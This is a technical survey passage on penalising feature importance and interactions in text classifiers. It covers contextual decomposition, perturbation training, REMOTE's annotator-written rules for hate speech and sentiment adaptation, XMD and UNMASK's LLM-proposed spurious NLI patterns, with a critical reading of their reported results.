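*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalises groups of features directly. It uses *contextual decomposition*, which splits every vector inside a network into a part $\beta$ that comes only from a chosen group of words and a part $\gamma$ that involves anything else. When the network multiplies two vectors, only the product of their $\beta$ parts remains in $\beta$. In the two-word model, if the group is just "immigrants", the product $x_1 x_2$ involves a word outside the group, so the importance of "immigrants" is $a$. The importance of the pair is $a + b + c$. A penalty on the single word would remove $a$ and leave $c$ unchanged, and a penalty on the pair could deal with the combination separately.

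Their explanation loss adds up the absolute differences between each chosen group's score and its target. The scores come from an ordinary forward pass of the network, so training needs no second derivatives.

In the clearest test of the idea, Rieger and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in training, then reversed the colours for testing. A single pixel shows only colour, while a group of pixels can show shape, so they penalised the importance of single pixels. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which still left more than two thirds of the digits misclassified. A penalty on squared gradients left accuracy at 0.2%, and one on a variant of IG raised it only to the 10% expected from guessing, so neither shifted the network from colour to shape.

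Their text experiments tested only single words. They planted words in film reviews to signal the label, trained an LSTM, and set the importance of those words to zero. With "text" in positive reviews and "video" in negative ones, accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 56.6% to 75.4%. With "the" and "a" as the signals, it rose from 57.8% to 68.2%. These results show that the penalty works on single words, but they don't show whether it can remove the effect of a combination while keeping the separate effects of its words.

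Transformers are a harder case. Janizek and colleagues say that extending contextual decomposition to attention layers is not straightforward. Jin and colleagues did apply it to BERT, where its phrase scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with people's ratings, less than half that of SOC. They also point out that the context leaks into $\beta$. At each nonlinear step $\sigma$, the original method computes

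$$\beta' = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\big],$$

leaving out constant terms. If $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero and $\beta$ is 2, the result is 1.5 when $\gamma = -1$ and 1 when $\gamma = -3$. The same word thus gets a different importance in different sentences, and the clean separation of $a$ from $c$ is lost.

### What a penalty leaves free between training examples

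In the two-word model, three numbers determine the score of every text. A neural network is far more flexible, so a penalty computed on its training examples may not constrain it elsewhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, using points on a plane where the classifier should ignore the vertical coordinate. They penalised the gradient with respect to that coordinate. The boundary between the classes became nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. The boundary straightened only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the network's weights.

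They prove a version of this for a simple family of random functions. Even if the slope in the irrelevant direction is zero at every training point, moving a distance $\delta$ in that direction changes the output by at least an amount proportional to $\delta$ and to how sharply the functions can bend. A developer can reduce the change by making the whole model smoother, but this also weakens its response to relevant features.

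Their alternative is to alter the irrelevant features and require the same label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon|\le\kappa} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x + \epsilon \odot m).$$

Here $m$ marks the irrelevant features and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. Training finds the most damaging change and then adjusts the model to withstand it. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on three image tasks.

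| Training | Digits with a decoy | Plant disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The contextual decomposition penalty had reached 97.2% accuracy in Rieger and colleagues' own decoy test. Heo and colleagues used a harder version, in which the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps places with the digit.

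Altering the input works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model with $D$ features that all reveal the answer but should be ignored, and one relevant feature whose noise has variance $1/K$. After training with random changes, the irrelevant features have a combined weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, this is 50% for ten such features and 90% for ninety. This is one reason adding the gradient penalty helped so much on the decoy images, where half of the pixels were irrelevant.

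Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the largest gradient in a region around each training example, and extend the method to BERT. They argue that Heo and colleagues' combined method neglects how the gradient changes near the example. Their proof assumes that limiting the gradient also limits how quickly the gradient changes, which isn't true in general. The conclusion holds without this assumption, because if the gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the region, the output cannot change by more than $\delta$ times the distance moved. In practice, the largest gradient is too hard to compute exactly, so this guarantee depends on how well training approximates it.

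For text, Heo and colleagues' argument is strongest against penalties on plain gradients. Occlusion and SOC compare the model's outputs with and without a word, so they don't depend on the slope at one point. But they cover only the contexts that occur in training or that the sampler proposes. If "immigrants" never appears near "border" in those contexts, a penalty on "immigrants" does not constrain how the model treats the two words together.

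Neither of the newer methods solves this, because both alter only the features marked as irrelevant. They also do not protect legitimate combinations. If "immigrants" is marked as irrelevant in a text containing "exterminate", the classifier must give the same answer whatever replaces it. This pushes $a + c$ towards zero, just as an occlusion penalty does.

### Where the two-word model stops resembling a transformer

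Setting $x_1$ to zero removes the word from the two-word model, but masking a word in a transformer creates an unusual input. Jumelet and Zuidema warn that a model may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, so part of a measured interaction may be a reaction to the masks. The IG result is also less reliable for BERT, where the path from zero embeddings adds almost no information.

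The parameters $a$, $b$ and $c$ can change independently, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters for every word, so a penalty on "immigrants" can also alter how it processes "refugees" or "exterminate". The model can also identify a group from words not on the list. The product $x_1 x_2$ ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a threat against immigrants from a report that immigrants fear extermination.

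Real texts also contain combinations of more than two words. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked random sets of words in film reviews and tried to predict DistilBERT's output from the words that remained. As they added more masked versions, predictions based on separate word effects stopped improving, while predictions that included combinations kept improving. The influential combinations were mostly nested. In a sample of 20 inputs, dropping one word from an influential combination left another influential combination more than 80% of the time. Pairs are therefore a reasonable place to start, though they don't cover everything.

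Finding the combinations still takes a lot of computation. An earlier method needs about 20,000 model runs to find combinations of up to five words in a 100-word text, and ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many. That many runs may be acceptable for examining one prediction, but an explanation loss has to be computed repeatedly during training. For now, an interaction penalty is practical only if someone has already named the combinations to penalise.

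## REMOTE: turning written explanations into rules and interaction penalties

An interaction penalty needs someone to specify which combinations of words are legitimate, but people can read only a small share of the texts a classifier will process. Yao and colleagues made a similar criticism of penalties on listed words, which they considered inflexible because they adjust only the importance of single words, and narrow in coverage because they act only on texts that people have commented on or that contain a listed word.

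Their alternative, REMOTE (Refining Language Model with Compositional Explanation), has annotators explain a classifier's mistakes in short structured statements. The system turns each explanation into a rule, finds unlabelled texts that fit the rule, and trains the classifier on them with penalties on importance and interaction scores.

REMOTE is for developers who download a classifier trained on one source of text and want to use it on another. They have unlabelled texts from the new source (the *target*) but no access to the original training data.

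### From a heat-map to a rule

In the paper's main example, a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive. An annotator sees a heat-map that colours each word by its sampling and occlusion (SOC) score, and notices that "distressing" has little importance. The annotator labels the sentence negative and describes the pattern:

- X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive".
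- X is a negative word and Z is a positive one.
- X comes immediately before Y, which comes immediately before Z.

The annotator also gives *refinement advice*, which here is to increase the importance of X.

The advice for this three-word pattern concerns only one of the words, but other explanations cover combinations of words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, quote one from the hate speech task that applies when a hateful word directly follows "dumb". The annotator asks to increase the importance of both words and the interaction score between them.

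A parser converts each explanation into a logical rule $B \rightarrow H$, where $B$ is the pattern and $H$ is the advice. It uses a dictionary that maps 301 common expressions to 83 logical terms. The system discards any rule that doesn't fit the sentence that prompted it. The parser handled about 85% of the explanations correctly at the first attempt, and the researchers then extended the dictionary until it handled them all. Without further changes, it parsed 92.2% of 116 new explanations correctly. The annotators' interface makes parsing easier by providing slots for the words and drop-down lists for the advice.

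### Strict and soft matching

Under *strict matching*, the example rule matches only sentences that contain "distressing" and "attractive" in the same arrangement. A rule can also specify a type of word, such as a hateful word or a person's name, and then any word of that type matches.

*Soft matching* relaxes the rule in three ways. First, it accepts words with similar meanings. The system looks for phrases whose BERT vectors point in nearly the same direction as the original phrase's. "Depressing" can replace "distressing", and "entertaining" can replace "attractive", so the rule also fits "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining."

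Second, soft matching tolerates some extra distance between words. If the rule allows $d_{\text{ref}}$ words between two words and the text has $d$, the score is 1 when $d \le d_{\text{ref}}$ and otherwise

$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac14\left(\frac{d - d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}| + 1}\right)^2,\; 0\right).$$

For "immediately before", $d_{\text{ref}}$ is 0, so one word in between gives a score of 0.75 and two give 0.

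Third, the system combines the scores with a soft version of logic:

$$\text{AND}(z_1, z_2) = \max(z_1 + z_2 - 1,\, 0), \qquad \text{OR}(z_1, z_2) = \min(z_1 + z_2,\, 1).$$

Suppose "depressing" scores 0.9 for similarity, "entertaining" scores 0.85 and everything else fits exactly. The sentence scores 0.75, which passes the threshold of 0.6 that Yao and colleagues used for film reviews. An extra word before "than" would lower the score to 0.5, and the system would reject the sentence. AND subtracts each condition's shortfall from 1, so explanations with more conditions are harder to match softly. Five conditions that each score 0.9 give a combined score of 0.5.

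REMOTE refined classifiers trained on two hate speech collections, HatEval (tweets from a 2019 competition) and Stormfront, for use on posts from Gab. It also refined a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon music reviews for use on film reviews (SST-2). The table shows how widely the explanations applied. Precision is the share of matched texts whose true label agrees with the explanation's label.

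| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that annotators read | 212 | 285 | 47 |
| Explanations they wrote | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Annotation time | 80 minutes | 94 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Strict matches (precision) | 329 (0.75) | 237 (0.72) | 1,308 (0.94) |
| Soft matches (precision) | 370 (0.69) | 278 (0.66) | 1,737 (0.92) |

Strict matching turns one explanation into about ten labelled posts in the first column and 45 labelled reviews in the last. Soft matching adds much less, and on Gab most of the additions are mislabelled. The precisions imply that only about 9 of the 41 extra posts in the first column are hateful, and about 13 of the 41 in the second. For film reviews, roughly 360 of the 429 additions are labelled correctly. Similarity of meaning therefore seems much more reliable for labelling sentiment than for labelling hate speech.

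### The loss

The matched texts supply both labels and advice. Yao and colleagues call the labels *noisy* because some are wrong. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the classification loss on the noisy labels and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the two penalties. For each matched text,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \sum_c\sum_u \big(\phi^c(u) - t^c_u\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \sum_c\sum_{u,v} \big(I^c(u,v) - \tau^c_{u,v}\big)^2.$$

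Here $\phi^c(u)$ is the importance of phrase $u$ for label $c$, and the interaction score $I^c(u,v)$ is the change in the importance of $u$ when $v$ is masked. The targets $t$ and $\tau$ are 0 if the annotator asked for a decrease and 1 if they asked for an increase. As with Liu and Avci's toxic words, a target of 1 only indicates the direction of the change.

The main version takes its labels from strict matches, which are more precise, and its advice from soft matches, which cover more texts. For hate speech, the annotators' explanations provide only hateful examples, so the researchers add 1,400 or 1,600 random Gab posts and label them harmless. Most of these labels are right because Gab has about ten harmless posts for every hateful one.

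The penalties take little compute because they apply only to phrases mentioned in the advice. In the HatEval experiment, 291 of the 370 soft-matched posts had a target for just one phrase or one pair. An iteration took about 50 seconds with the penalties and 30 without. People name the combinations, so training doesn't need a compute-heavy search to find them.

### Results with equal annotation time

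Yao and colleagues compared explanations with ordinary labels collected in the same amount of annotation time. Labelling a Gab post took 12 seconds, inspecting its heat-map took 5 and writing an explanation took 25. The 80 minutes spent on 34 explanations would have been enough for 394 ordinary labels. They trained three baselines on ordinary labels. The first used plain fine-tuning. The second, L2 regularisation, also penalised changes to the source model's parameters, and the third, distillation, kept the new model's predictions close to the source model's.

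The table shows results for BERT-Large, a version of BERT about three times the usual size. F1 is measured on the target data and given in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs. The false positive rate difference (FPRD) is measured on template sentences and given in percentage points.

| Training | HatEval to Gab: F1 | FPRD | Stormfront to Gab: F1 | FPRD | Amazon to SST-2: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
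| Source model, unchanged | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 124.3 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 17.1 | 87.7 ± 1.0 |
| Ordinary labels, fine-tuning | 40.7 ± 0.6 | 175.1 | 45.0 ± 3.1 | 24.3 | 88.5 ± 1.1 |
| Ordinary labels, L2 | 41.8 ± 1.8 | 102.2 | 45.3 ± 1.9 | 12.2 | 88.9 ± 1.6 |
| Ordinary labels, distillation | 43.3 ± 2.0 | 132.7 | 48.8 ± 1.1 | 23.4 | 89.4 ± 0.4 |
| REMOTE, penalties only | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 55.5 | 45.7 ± 0.9 | 0.5 | 89.4 ± 0.2 |
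| REMOTE, penalties and noisy labels | 46.1 ± 1.0 | 15.3 | 52.2 ± 0.4 | 10.0 | 90.3 ± 0.2 |
| All target labels | 52.5 ± 0.4 | 98.0 | 53.8 ± 1.6 | 142.3 | 94.4 ± 0.4 |

Labelling all 22,132 Gab posts would take about 74 hours at the same speed. In the HatEval experiment, 80 minutes of explanations achieved 70% of the improvement from full labelling, compared with 44% for plain fine-tuning on ordinary labels. REMOTE also left a much lower FPRD than full labelling. The refined model's F1 on HatEval itself fell only from 63.7% to 62.0%, but in the Stormfront experiment, F1 on the original forum fell from 59.5% to 49.0%.

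The sentiment results are weaker. REMOTE improved F1 by 2.6 points, about 39% of the gain from full labelling, and beat distillation by less than one point.

Unpaired t-tests on the F1 scores are consistent with these results. The tests compared REMOTE with each baseline, using both BERT-Large and RoBERTa, but did not cover FPRD. On hate speech, 11 of the 12 differences were significant at the 0.05 level. The exception was distillation with BERT-Large in the HatEval experiment ($p = 0.096$), so distillation, the strongest baseline there, may be nearly as good as REMOTE. On sentiment, only 2 of 6 differences were significant, with $p$-values of 0.025 and 0.049, and neither is convincing in a set of 18 tests.

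The FPRD results depend heavily on the model. With RoBERTa, REMOTE raised F1 from 30.9% to 44.7% in the HatEval experiment, but FPRD rose from 61.6 to 97.8. In the Stormfront experiment, FPRD rose from 43.8 to 77.5. When the researchers took the noisy labels from soft matches instead of strict ones, FPRD dropped to 8.6 for HatEval and 19.2 for Stormfront, while F1 changed by less than one point. A small change in training can evidently change FPRD a lot, and Yao and colleagues don't report how much it varies across runs.

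The time comparison covers labelling, inspecting heat-maps and writing explanations, but leaves out the time two other annotators spent checking each explanation and the time spent extending the parser's dictionary. The researchers also tuned every method on 2,766 labelled Gab posts, which would take about nine hours to label. Since every method was tuned this way, the tuning doesn't obviously favour REMOTE, but a developer with only 80 minutes could not repeat the procedure.

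### Separating labels, matching and penalties

REMOTE combines several changes, and the higher F1 scores could come from any of them. Experiments with the ordinary-sized BERT help separate their effects. Each pair below gives target F1, then FPRD.

| Training | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Amazon to SST-2 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, unchanged | 29.5 / 115.6 | 42.1 / 16.0 | 83.5 |
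| Ordinary labels, fine-tuning | 41.0 / 302.6 | 45.6 / 20.3 | 86.7 |
| Noisy labels from strict matches | 45.1 / 80.2 | 49.0 / 59.2 | 86.0 |
| Noisy labels from soft matches | 45.4 / 57.9 | 47.9 / 164.0 | 86.3 |
| Strict noisy labels, L2 | 46.3 / 77.1 | 49.9 / 86.4 | 86.8 |
| Penalties only (SOC) | 39.9 / 56.2 | 45.7 / 12.6 | 85.3 |
| Strict noisy labels and SOC penalties | 46.6 / 49.0 | 51.1 / 34.6 | 87.3 |
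| Strict noisy labels and IG penalties | 47.2 / 129.5 | 49.5 / 12.8 | 87.0 |

(Another table in the paper gives the fine-tuning results for Gab under the opposite dataset headings, apparently by mistake.)

Most of the gain in F1 comes from the noisy labels. In the HatEval experiment, fine-tuning on them without a penalty raises F1 by 15.6 points, and the SOC penalties add 1.5. In the Stormfront experiment, the labels add 6.9 points and the penalties 2.1. The penalties improve F1 over L2 regularisation on the same labels by only 0.3 and 1.2 points respectively, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

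The noisily labelled posts probably work well as training data because so many of them are hateful. An annotator would find about 36 hateful posts among 394 random Gab posts, while the 329 strict matches include about 247, nearly seven times as many. Yao and colleagues accept that random sampling puts ordinary labels at a disadvantage, since it doesn't target the cases where the source model goes wrong. A fairer comparison might use the same annotation time to label posts selected by keyword search, but they did not test this.

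The penalties had a clearer effect on bias. Adding SOC penalties to the strict noisy labels lowered FPRD from 80.2 to 49.0 in one experiment and from 59.2 to 34.6 in the other. In the second experiment, FPRD was still twice that of the unchanged source model, so the penalties there only partly offset the bias that the noisy labels had introduced. Penalties based on integrated gradients (IG) lowered FPRD in the Stormfront experiment and raised it in the HatEval one.

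Even the version that uses only penalties gives the classifier label information, because an instruction to raise a word's importance for the label "hate" pushes the classifier towards that label whenever the word appears. Some of the 10-point gain in F1 from penalties in the HatEval experiment may therefore come from teaching the model more hateful words, as Liu and Avci did with their list of toxic terms.

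The choice of explanations supports this reading. The researchers also collected explanations of harmless posts, which would correct false alarms about identity terms. On their own, these raised F1 only from 29.5% to 32.1% in the HatEval experiment, and FPRD rose from 115.6 to 175.3. Explanations of hateful posts gave an F1 of 39.9% and an FPRD of 56.2, and the main experiments use only those. When explaining a hateful post, an annotator may still advise reducing an identity term's importance so that the model relies on "parasite" instead of "jews".

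Soft matching made little difference to how well the penalties worked. With no noisy labels, applying the advice to soft rather than strict matches raised F1 from 38.8% to 39.9% in the HatEval experiment, from 43.8% to 45.7% in the Stormfront one and from 85.2% to 85.3% on film reviews. Yao and colleagues call the tolerance for extra distance between words important, but removing it in the Stormfront experiment lowered F1 by only 0.9 points, when the original score had a standard deviation of 1.4. Removing it also improved FPRD from 12.6 to 5.2.

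These comparisons do not show how much matching itself helps, because even strict matching applies each explanation to many texts. A control model penalised only on the 34 posts that annotators explained would help measure this, but Yao and colleagues do not include one. When they used only ten explanations, chosen at random, the full method reached an F1 of 45.6% in the HatEval experiment, close to its score with all 34. In the Stormfront experiment, its F1 was 44.5% with ten explanations and 51.1% with all 40.

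### Importance against interaction

One ablation tests the interaction penalty by itself. It uses BERT and the advice from soft matches, without noisy labels.

| Penalty | HatEval to Gab: F1 | FPRD | Stormfront to Gab: F1 | FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 29.5 ± 2.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 16.0 |
| Importance only | 36.8 ± 4.7 | 39.8 | 44.6 ± 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Interaction only | 31.8 ± 0.5 | 170.7 | 43.2 ± 0.1 | 8.5 |
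| Both | 39.9 ± 4.4 | 56.2 | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 12.6 |

Yao and colleagues' evidence for the interaction penalty is weak, although they conclude that both penalties can improve performance and reduce bias. Adding it to the importance penalty raised F1 by 3.1 points in one experiment and 1.1 in the other. With three runs per setting, each gain is slightly smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily produce both. The addition also worsened FPRD, which rose from 39.8 to 56.2 and from 7.2 to 12.6. Used alone, the interaction penalty raised FPRD well above the source model's in the HatEval experiment but roughly halved it in the Stormfront one.

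The two-word model suggests why an interaction penalty might not reduce false alarms. False alarms come from $a$, the effect of "immigrants" alone, and pushing the interaction score $c$ towards 1 does not constrain $a$. A real network uses the same parameters for both effects, so training that strengthens the effect of the combination might also strengthen the effect of the single word. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

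The versions being compared also apply penalties to different sets of posts. Most matched posts in the HatEval experiment had advice about only one phrase or one pair, so dropping either kind of advice removes some posts from the penalty altogether. The version with both penalties therefore benefits from more posts as well as richer advice.

FPRD is also a poor test of an interaction penalty because it counts false alarms on harmless templates. It doesn't measure whether a classifier recognises a threat against a group while ignoring an accidental pairing such as "immigrants" and "border". A more direct test would plant two spurious combinations alongside genuine ones that share their words, then check whether the penalty removes only the spurious ones. Bastings and colleagues' planted rules would be a good starting point.

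An earlier experiment outside text has a similar limitation. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and encouraged them to give more importance to race and its interactions with other features. The share of Black defendants wrongly classed as future offenders fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants from 22% to 20%, while accuracy stayed about the same. Hiding race from the network gave 44% and 23%, respectively. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sensitive feature should always have zero importance. But the experiment raised the importance of race and its interactions together, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

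### XMD: back to single words

Writing explanations requires more expertise than marking words, according to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey, and Yao and colleagues had three computer science graduate students write them for REMOTE. Of the 15 studies in the survey, REMOTE was the only one to collect explanations of how the annotator reasoned. The survey also reports that people giving free-form feedback often want to describe combinations of features, but that lay people are bad at correcting importance scores numerically. REMOTE's advice to increase or decrease a score fits both findings, although its use of X, Y and Z may not suit lay people.

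*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) uses a much simpler form of feedback than REMOTE. It is an open-source tool with a web page where users click on a highlighted word and choose to add or remove importance. Xiang Ren worked on both systems. Like REMOTE, XMD uses targets of 0 and 1, but it has no patterns, matching or interaction scores.

The tool has two views. One shows the importance of each word in a single training text, but only for texts that the model classified correctly, so a harmless post that the model flags because of "muslims" never appears there. The other view ranks words by their average importance across the data. If a user removes "muslims" there, the word's target importance becomes zero in every text that contains it, which is the same as penalising a word list.

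Lee and colleagues tested XMD with simulated feedback instead of real users. For sentiment, they took the feedback from existing human rationales for SST-2. With a squared-error penalty, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 94.5% on long film reviews and from 89.0% to 91.8% on Yelp, but fell from 89.1% to 88.4% on Amazon reviews. An absolute-error penalty improved accuracy on all three.

For hate speech, Lee and colleagues trained on Stormfront and used a penalty to remove the importance of identity terms. They tried six versions, which differed in the loss and in whether the penalty covered texts the model had classified correctly, incorrectly or both. On three datasets the model hadn't been trained on, 10 of the 18 results were better than without a penalty. Penalising only the misclassified texts, with squared error, raised accuracy on Gab from 64.5% to 67.9%, while penalising only the correctly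 classified ones, with absolute error, lowered it to 59.3%. They don't report FPRD, so these results don't show whether identity terms caused fewer false alarms.

With XMD, two graduate students needed about 60 seconds per text to correct highlighted words, compared with about 110 seconds to mark a rationale from scratch. But highlighted words can only show which parts of a text matter, not how they fit together, as Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) explain in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*. They also found almost no studies that compare different ways of learning from explanations, so it is valuable that Yao and colleagues separated noisy labels from penalties, even with only three runs.

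### Later work on interactions

Most research on interactions since 2021 has not used human advice about particular words. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) proposes two losses that encourage or penalise interactions according to how many features they involve. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) penalises all interactions to train networks whose output is a sum of separate effects. In the two-word model, such a penalty would push $c$ towards zero whether the second word was "exterminate" or "border".

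Other researchers have collected human judgements about combinations but used them only for evaluation. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, asked several annotators to mark which parts of one text they had connected with which parts of another when doing natural language inference (NLI) or fact-checking. They compared these connections with those that fine-tuned models used. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) uses legal cases in which people have marked words as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden to calculate what share of a legal language model's interaction effects is reliable. Either kind of annotation could supply targets for an interaction penalty, but neither paper trains a model that way.

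Methods that guide training with human annotations still tend to set targets for individual features, as Ghitu and colleagues did in 2025. Yao and colleagues' small ablation therefore appears to remain the most direct test of an interaction penalty on a text classifier.

Repeating it on a larger language model would raise a further problem, because the interactions themselves may be unstable. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured interactions between the words of multiple-choice questions in 50 open models. Their score for a set of words $S$ is

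$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'}),$$

where $v(x_{S'})$ is the model's output with every word outside $S'$ masked. For two words, this is the four-output difference that gives $c$ in the two-word model.

They then changed the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the model gave the same answer to both prompts, most of the large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

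A penalty computed under one prompt might therefore correct an interaction that looks quite different under another. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among few words were more stable than those among many, and that fine-tuning and larger models made them more stable. This favours penalties on pairs, like REMOTE's, over penalties on longer combinations. The full calculation is also far too slow for training. The 13 words in the question about eggs require 8,192 masked versions, whereas a single pair needs four.

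Advice to increase an interaction may be harder to implement than advice to reduce one. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning mainly removes noise-like interactions from language models and rarely creates reliable new ones. After a brief early stage, fine-tuning adds many interactions that fit only the training data. An interaction penalty with a target of 1 directly trains the model towards a particular new interaction, so it might succeed where ordinary fine-tuning does not. However, the resulting interaction could hold only in the matched texts.

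## UNMASK: patterns written as code and checked by editing the text

REMOTE's rules can describe combinations of words, but people have to write them and can only cover patterns they notice. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose the patterns instead. Each pattern is a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so it can check a sentence's length or how many words two sentences share, as well as whether particular words appear. UNMASK then tests which patterns a trained classifier uses and retrains the classifier to rely less on them.

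### Negation and word overlap in NLI data

The main test of UNMASK is natural language inference (NLI), where researchers already know of several biases. Crowd workers usually create the data by reading a premise and writing hypotheses that follow from it, contradict it or do neither, and their habits affect the wording. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, examined SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs based on photo captions. The phrase "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 of its hypotheses, all of them contradictions. A small classifier given only the hypotheses reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% when it was also given the premises.

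Negation words are also a strong cue in MNLI, which covers more kinds of text. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) count 14,671 training pairs that contain a negation word, 76% of which are contradictions.

The other well-known bias is word overlap. A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it, so a classifier can learn to answer "entailment" whenever the overlap is high. HANS is a test set designed to expose this habit. All the words in its hypotheses come from the premises, but half of the hypotheses don't follow. These misleading pairs are of three kinds:

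- **Reordered words:** "The pilot thanked the nurse" does not entail "The nurse thanked the pilot".
- **An unbroken run of words:** "The baker near the singer fell" does not entail "The singer fell".
- **A complete clause:** "If the guard slept, the thief escaped" does not entail "The guard slept".

In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI. Answering "entailment" every time would score 50%, and BERT almost always gave that answer. Among the misleading pairs, it was right on 9.5% of those where the hypothesis reordered words from the premise, 1.4% of those where it copied an unbroken run of words, and 5.3% of those where it copied a clause.

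### From 625 candidates to ten patterns

For NLI, UNMASK works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five patterns that recur but should not matter to the task, which gives 625 candidates.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code does what its description says, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. Removing failures and near-duplicates leaves 172 patterns.
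3. Statistical tests look for patterns that go with a label in 70% of the pairs, then repeat the test on the other 30%. A score based on the strength of the link, the share of the label's texts that have the pattern and the share of the pattern's texts that have the label picks out the best ten.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts that contain a pattern so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label of the new text without knowing what it should be.
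5. The classifier processes both versions. If removing the pattern lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

The quantity in the last step is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y \mid x_j^{\text{edit}}) - p(y \mid x_j)\big],$$

where $x_j$ is the original text, $x_j^{\text{edit}}$ the rewritten one and $y$ the label that goes with the pattern. This is close to an occlusion score with the sign reversed, except that it scores a whole pattern and puts fluent text in its place instead of a mask.

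### One pattern from start to finish

One of the ten patterns is a negation word in the hypothesis. Its code has the form `any(w in hypothesis.split() for w in ['never', 'no', 'not', ...])`, where the full list has 21 words.

The statistics come from the 30% of pairs held back for the second test, about 500 for each label. The published percentages imply that about 158 of the 500 contradictions and about 140 of the 1,000 other pairs contain a listed word. The odds of a contradiction are therefore 158 to 140 (1.13) with a listed word and 342 to 860 (0.40) without one. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 2.8, close to the reported 2.86.

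In one MNLI pair, the premise states that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be built as pagodas. The hypothesis denies this and adds that "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, and the code now returns false.

But the new hypothesis still contains a negation. The code misses it because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The code is also case-sensitive, so it misses "No" at the start of a hypothesis. If a classifier responds to negation in general, testing it with rewrites like this one will underestimate the effect of negation. It may also overestimate the effect, because the same rewrite removed three other patterns and the word "all" from the premise.

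Across 421 rewritten pairs, removing the listed words lowered BERT's probability of a contradiction by 7.9 points on average.

### Which patterns the classifiers use

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Rewritten pairs | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words make up over half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
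| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
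| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
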